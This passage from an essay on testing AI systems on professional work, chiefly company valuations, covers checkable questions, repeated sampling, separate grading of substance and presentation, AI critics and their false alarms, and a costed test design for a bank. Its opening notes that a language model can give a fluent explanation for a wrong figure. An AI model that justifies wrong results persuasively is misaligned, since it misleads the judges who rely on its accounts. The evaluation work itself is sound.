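A student who can't explain a decision when questioned probably didn't make it, but a language model can produce a fluent explanation for almost any figure, including a wrong one. Dr Fox also got through half an hour of questions. Judges therefore need questions whose answers they can check, such as "What inflation rate did you use to get 6.8%?" To preserve the blinding, both the AI and the professional should answer in writing, and the organisers should deliver the answers after the same delay and in the same style.

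A judge can learn more by using the work than by discussing it. Suppose a judge opens the two spreadsheets and raises expected inflation from 3% to 5%, leaving everything else the same in real terms. In the correct spreadsheet, next year's cash flow rises slightly, to €10.2 million, its growth rate rises to 5% and the nominal discount rate rises to about 12.1%. The value stays at €143 million, as it should, because inflation alone doesn't make this company more valuable. In the other spreadsheet, the discount rate stays at 6.8% and the value jumps from €263 million to more than €560 million. The judge can see from this jump that something is badly wrong, even without spotting the mismatched rates.

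This works only if the spreadsheet contains live formulas. If a valuer had typed in 10% as a fixed number, a correct valuation would also move, to about €204 million, so an unexpected result is a reason to look further, not an automatic fail.

### Sampling more than once

An AI system may produce a correct valuation on one run and a wrong one on the next, given the same files. If each system submits only one deliverable per task, the organisers can't tell a system that always fails on a tenth of the tasks from one that fails a tenth of the time on every task.

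Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They had each model answer every question six times. If c of n answers are correct, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, then for k answers drawn at random,

chance that at least one is right = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

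chance that all are right = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

If a model answers a question six times and is right five times, any four of those answers will include at least one right answer, but all four will be right in only 5 of the 15 possible selections, or 33%. The 100% chance of at least one right answer is useful to someone who can recognise it and discard the rest, while the 33% chance that all four are right is useful to someone who has to rely on every answer.

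The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the strictest score was the chance of getting all four variants right four times each. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, and its strictest score was 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 91.2% of the time on a single try, but its strictest score was 63.0%, so the gap between the two models grew from 6.6 points to 29.4.

About half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model always got wrong, and about half from questions that it sometimes got wrong. Repeating a task reveals only the inconsistent failures, so the organisers also need variants to find the consistent ones. In one group of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused few failures. A valuation test could similarly include the same company with its forecasts in real terms, or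 with a loss in the first year.

Kelly and colleagues kept questions that some model had already got wrong, so their figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but they didn't have to answer each one 16 times. A fair test would also have professionals value several variants, though few organisers could afford to have them repeat each one.

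For deliverables, the worst result matters as well as the average, but finding rare disasters takes a large sample. If one deliverable in 55 is dangerous, as with GPT-5's work in GDPval, the test's organisers would need to sample about 164 for a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous one.

### Grading substance and presentation separately

Marking substance and presentation separately helps, but a grader who gives both marks may still give a tidy spreadsheet the benefit of the doubt on its calculations. Using different graders for each mark is safer. One group would judge the substance of every valuation in the same plain template, and another would judge the presentation of the original documents.

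MYCIN's evaluators put all the prescriptions into a standard format, which was easy because a prescription is short. Reformatting a long report is riskier because an AI system that rewrites one may fix an error or introduce a new one, so somebody has to check that the figures and claims haven't changed. Some content also depends on its form, such as a chart that makes a trend clear.

Two experiments on GDPval's tasks suggest that graders respond to how a page looks when they have a free choice, but mostly don't when they use a content rubric. When graders had a free choice, GPT-5's win rate rose by five points with the formatting prompt. When Singh and colleagues graded Gemini 4 Carbon with a rubric, it scored 88.1% with a tool for viewing images and 88.2% without it. This is only a hint, because the two experiments tested different models and different changes.

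### Letting AI look for errors

AI critics can read every line of a deliverable in minutes. In Litvak's experiment, the best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best single model similarly caught 71.6% of the inserted errors, and all the models combined caught 83.3%. Human reviewers in Schroter's experiment caught about 29% of the major errors, although those were different errors in different papers.

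In the same benchmark, human reviewers made 80% of the comments about a paper's novelty or overall contribution, while AI reviewers concentrated more on individual claims, experiments and formal mathematics. An AI critic is therefore a promising aid for a human judge, who can use the time saved to consider whether the valuation makes sense for this company.

But Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and combining several critics combines their false alarms too. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), human experts and AI systems looked for usability problems in screenshots of software. The false-positive rate was 17% for Gemini, 18% for ChatGPT, and 0% to 14% for the human inspectors. Many of the AI systems' false alarms were about visual details, such as labels reported as misaligned that were actually aligned.

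False alarms are a bigger problem when serious errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 valuations contain a serious error, and an AI critic flags 70% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones. It raises 7 correct alarms and 18 false ones. A judge who believes every alarm will reject 18 sound valuations, and one who gets used to false alarms may start ignoring the correct ones.

Evidence on whether people handle such advice well is mixed. Dong and colleagues found that raters' average error against the reference scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on the five-point scale after they saw the AI's comments. However, the person who set the reference scores had also seen those comments, so some of the improvement came from both sides having seen the same advice. The raters were also looking at the videos' scores for a second time, which might have helped even without AI.

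In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts identified brief awakenings in sleep recordings. With AI help, they were often more accurate than the AI alone at the counts that matter clinically, but usually no better at identifying individual awakenings. Some relied too much on the AI and accepted its false positives.

Judges should record their own verdict before they see the AI critic's comments, then record any change. This keeps an independent human verdict and lets the organisers see whether the critic helped. The critic should examine the professional's work as well as the tested system's, and preferably come from a different developer than that system, since a model may overlook the kind of error it makes itself.

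### A complete design for valuations

Suppose a bank wants to know whether it can use an AI system to value small companies. It could combine these methods as follows.

The bank invents 120 companies and specifies their forecasts, so it can work out an acceptable range for each price in advance. About a third of the companies are variants of others, with a change such as stating the forecasts in real terms. Two valuation experts solve each case independently before it goes into the test. One professional values each company, and the AI system values each one three times, for a total of 480 valuations. Both must submit a spreadsheet with live formulas.

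Eight candidate judges first review 40 practice valuations with planted errors, and the bank drops any judge whose d′ on polished work is low. The main test includes another 24 planted errors, about one for every ten real entries. They include arithmetic mistakes, mismatched assumptions like the one about inflation, and omissions.

A program checks whether each of the 480 prices is within its range and tests what happens when inflation changes. Two judges then separately examine the professional's valuation of each company and one of the AI's three, chosen at random. They see the valuations in a plain template and have 90 minutes for each, in which they can send the author up to three written questions. They fill in a short checklist in which a few criteria are fatal, say whether anything else would stop them from using the valuation, and state how confident they are. They see an AI critic's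 comments only after doing this. Other graders mark the presentation.

| Stage | Expert hours |
|---|---|
| Writing and solving 120 cases, at 3 to 8 hours each | 360–960 |
| 120 professional valuations, at 7 hours each | 840 |
| Testing eight judges on 40 valuations each | 480 |
| Judging 264 valuations twice | 792 |
| Valuing and judging 30 real companies | 390 |
| Total | about 2,900–3,500 |

That is well over a year's work for one person. But grading a single model on GDPval also takes over 2,000 hours, and most of the bank's cases and professional valuations could be reused for the next model.

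The main result is the share of valuations that are usable. A valuation is usable if its price is within range, it fails no fatal criterion and the judges find no other serious error. Before the test, the bank sets a margin for how much worse the AI may do than the professionals, as in one side of an equivalence test. If 90% of the AI's valuations and 90% of the professionals' are usable, a test with 120 companies and a margin of 10 percentage points gives the AI slightly more than an 80% chance of passing. With a margin of 5 points, a similar chance would require about 445 companies.

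Suppose 108 of the professionals' valuations and 106 of the AI's are usable. The AI is 1.7 points behind, and the lower end of the 90% interval is about 8 points behind, so the AI passes. If only 103 of the AI's valuations were usable, the lower end would be about 11 points behind and the AI would fail.

The bank should also report the largest overvaluation in euros and the share of companies for which all three AI attempts passed the automatic checks. If none of the 360 AI valuations contains a dangerous error and the attempts are independent, the true rate of such errors is probably below 0.8%. But attempts at the same company tend to share errors, so treating each company as one observation gives a more cautious limit of 2.5%.

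The €263 million valuation would fail this test even if both judges liked it, because its price is far outside the range. The bank still needs the judges because a price range can't reveal a misleading summary or a missing warning, and because the bank won't have a known price to check against when it works for real clients. Since the bank knows which of the 120 companies each side valued correctly, it can also see whether its judges miss the AI's errors more often than the professionals' errors. If they do, their agreement on other work isn't a good reason to trust that work.

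This is why the table includes 30 real companies. The AI and a professional each forecast the companies' cash flows and value them, and the same judges give their verdicts with no answer to check against. After a year, the bank compares both sets of forecasts with the actual cash flows. Unpredictable news will affect both, so the bank should compare the AI's error with the professionals' rather than consider its size alone. It should also tell the judges how each case turned out.
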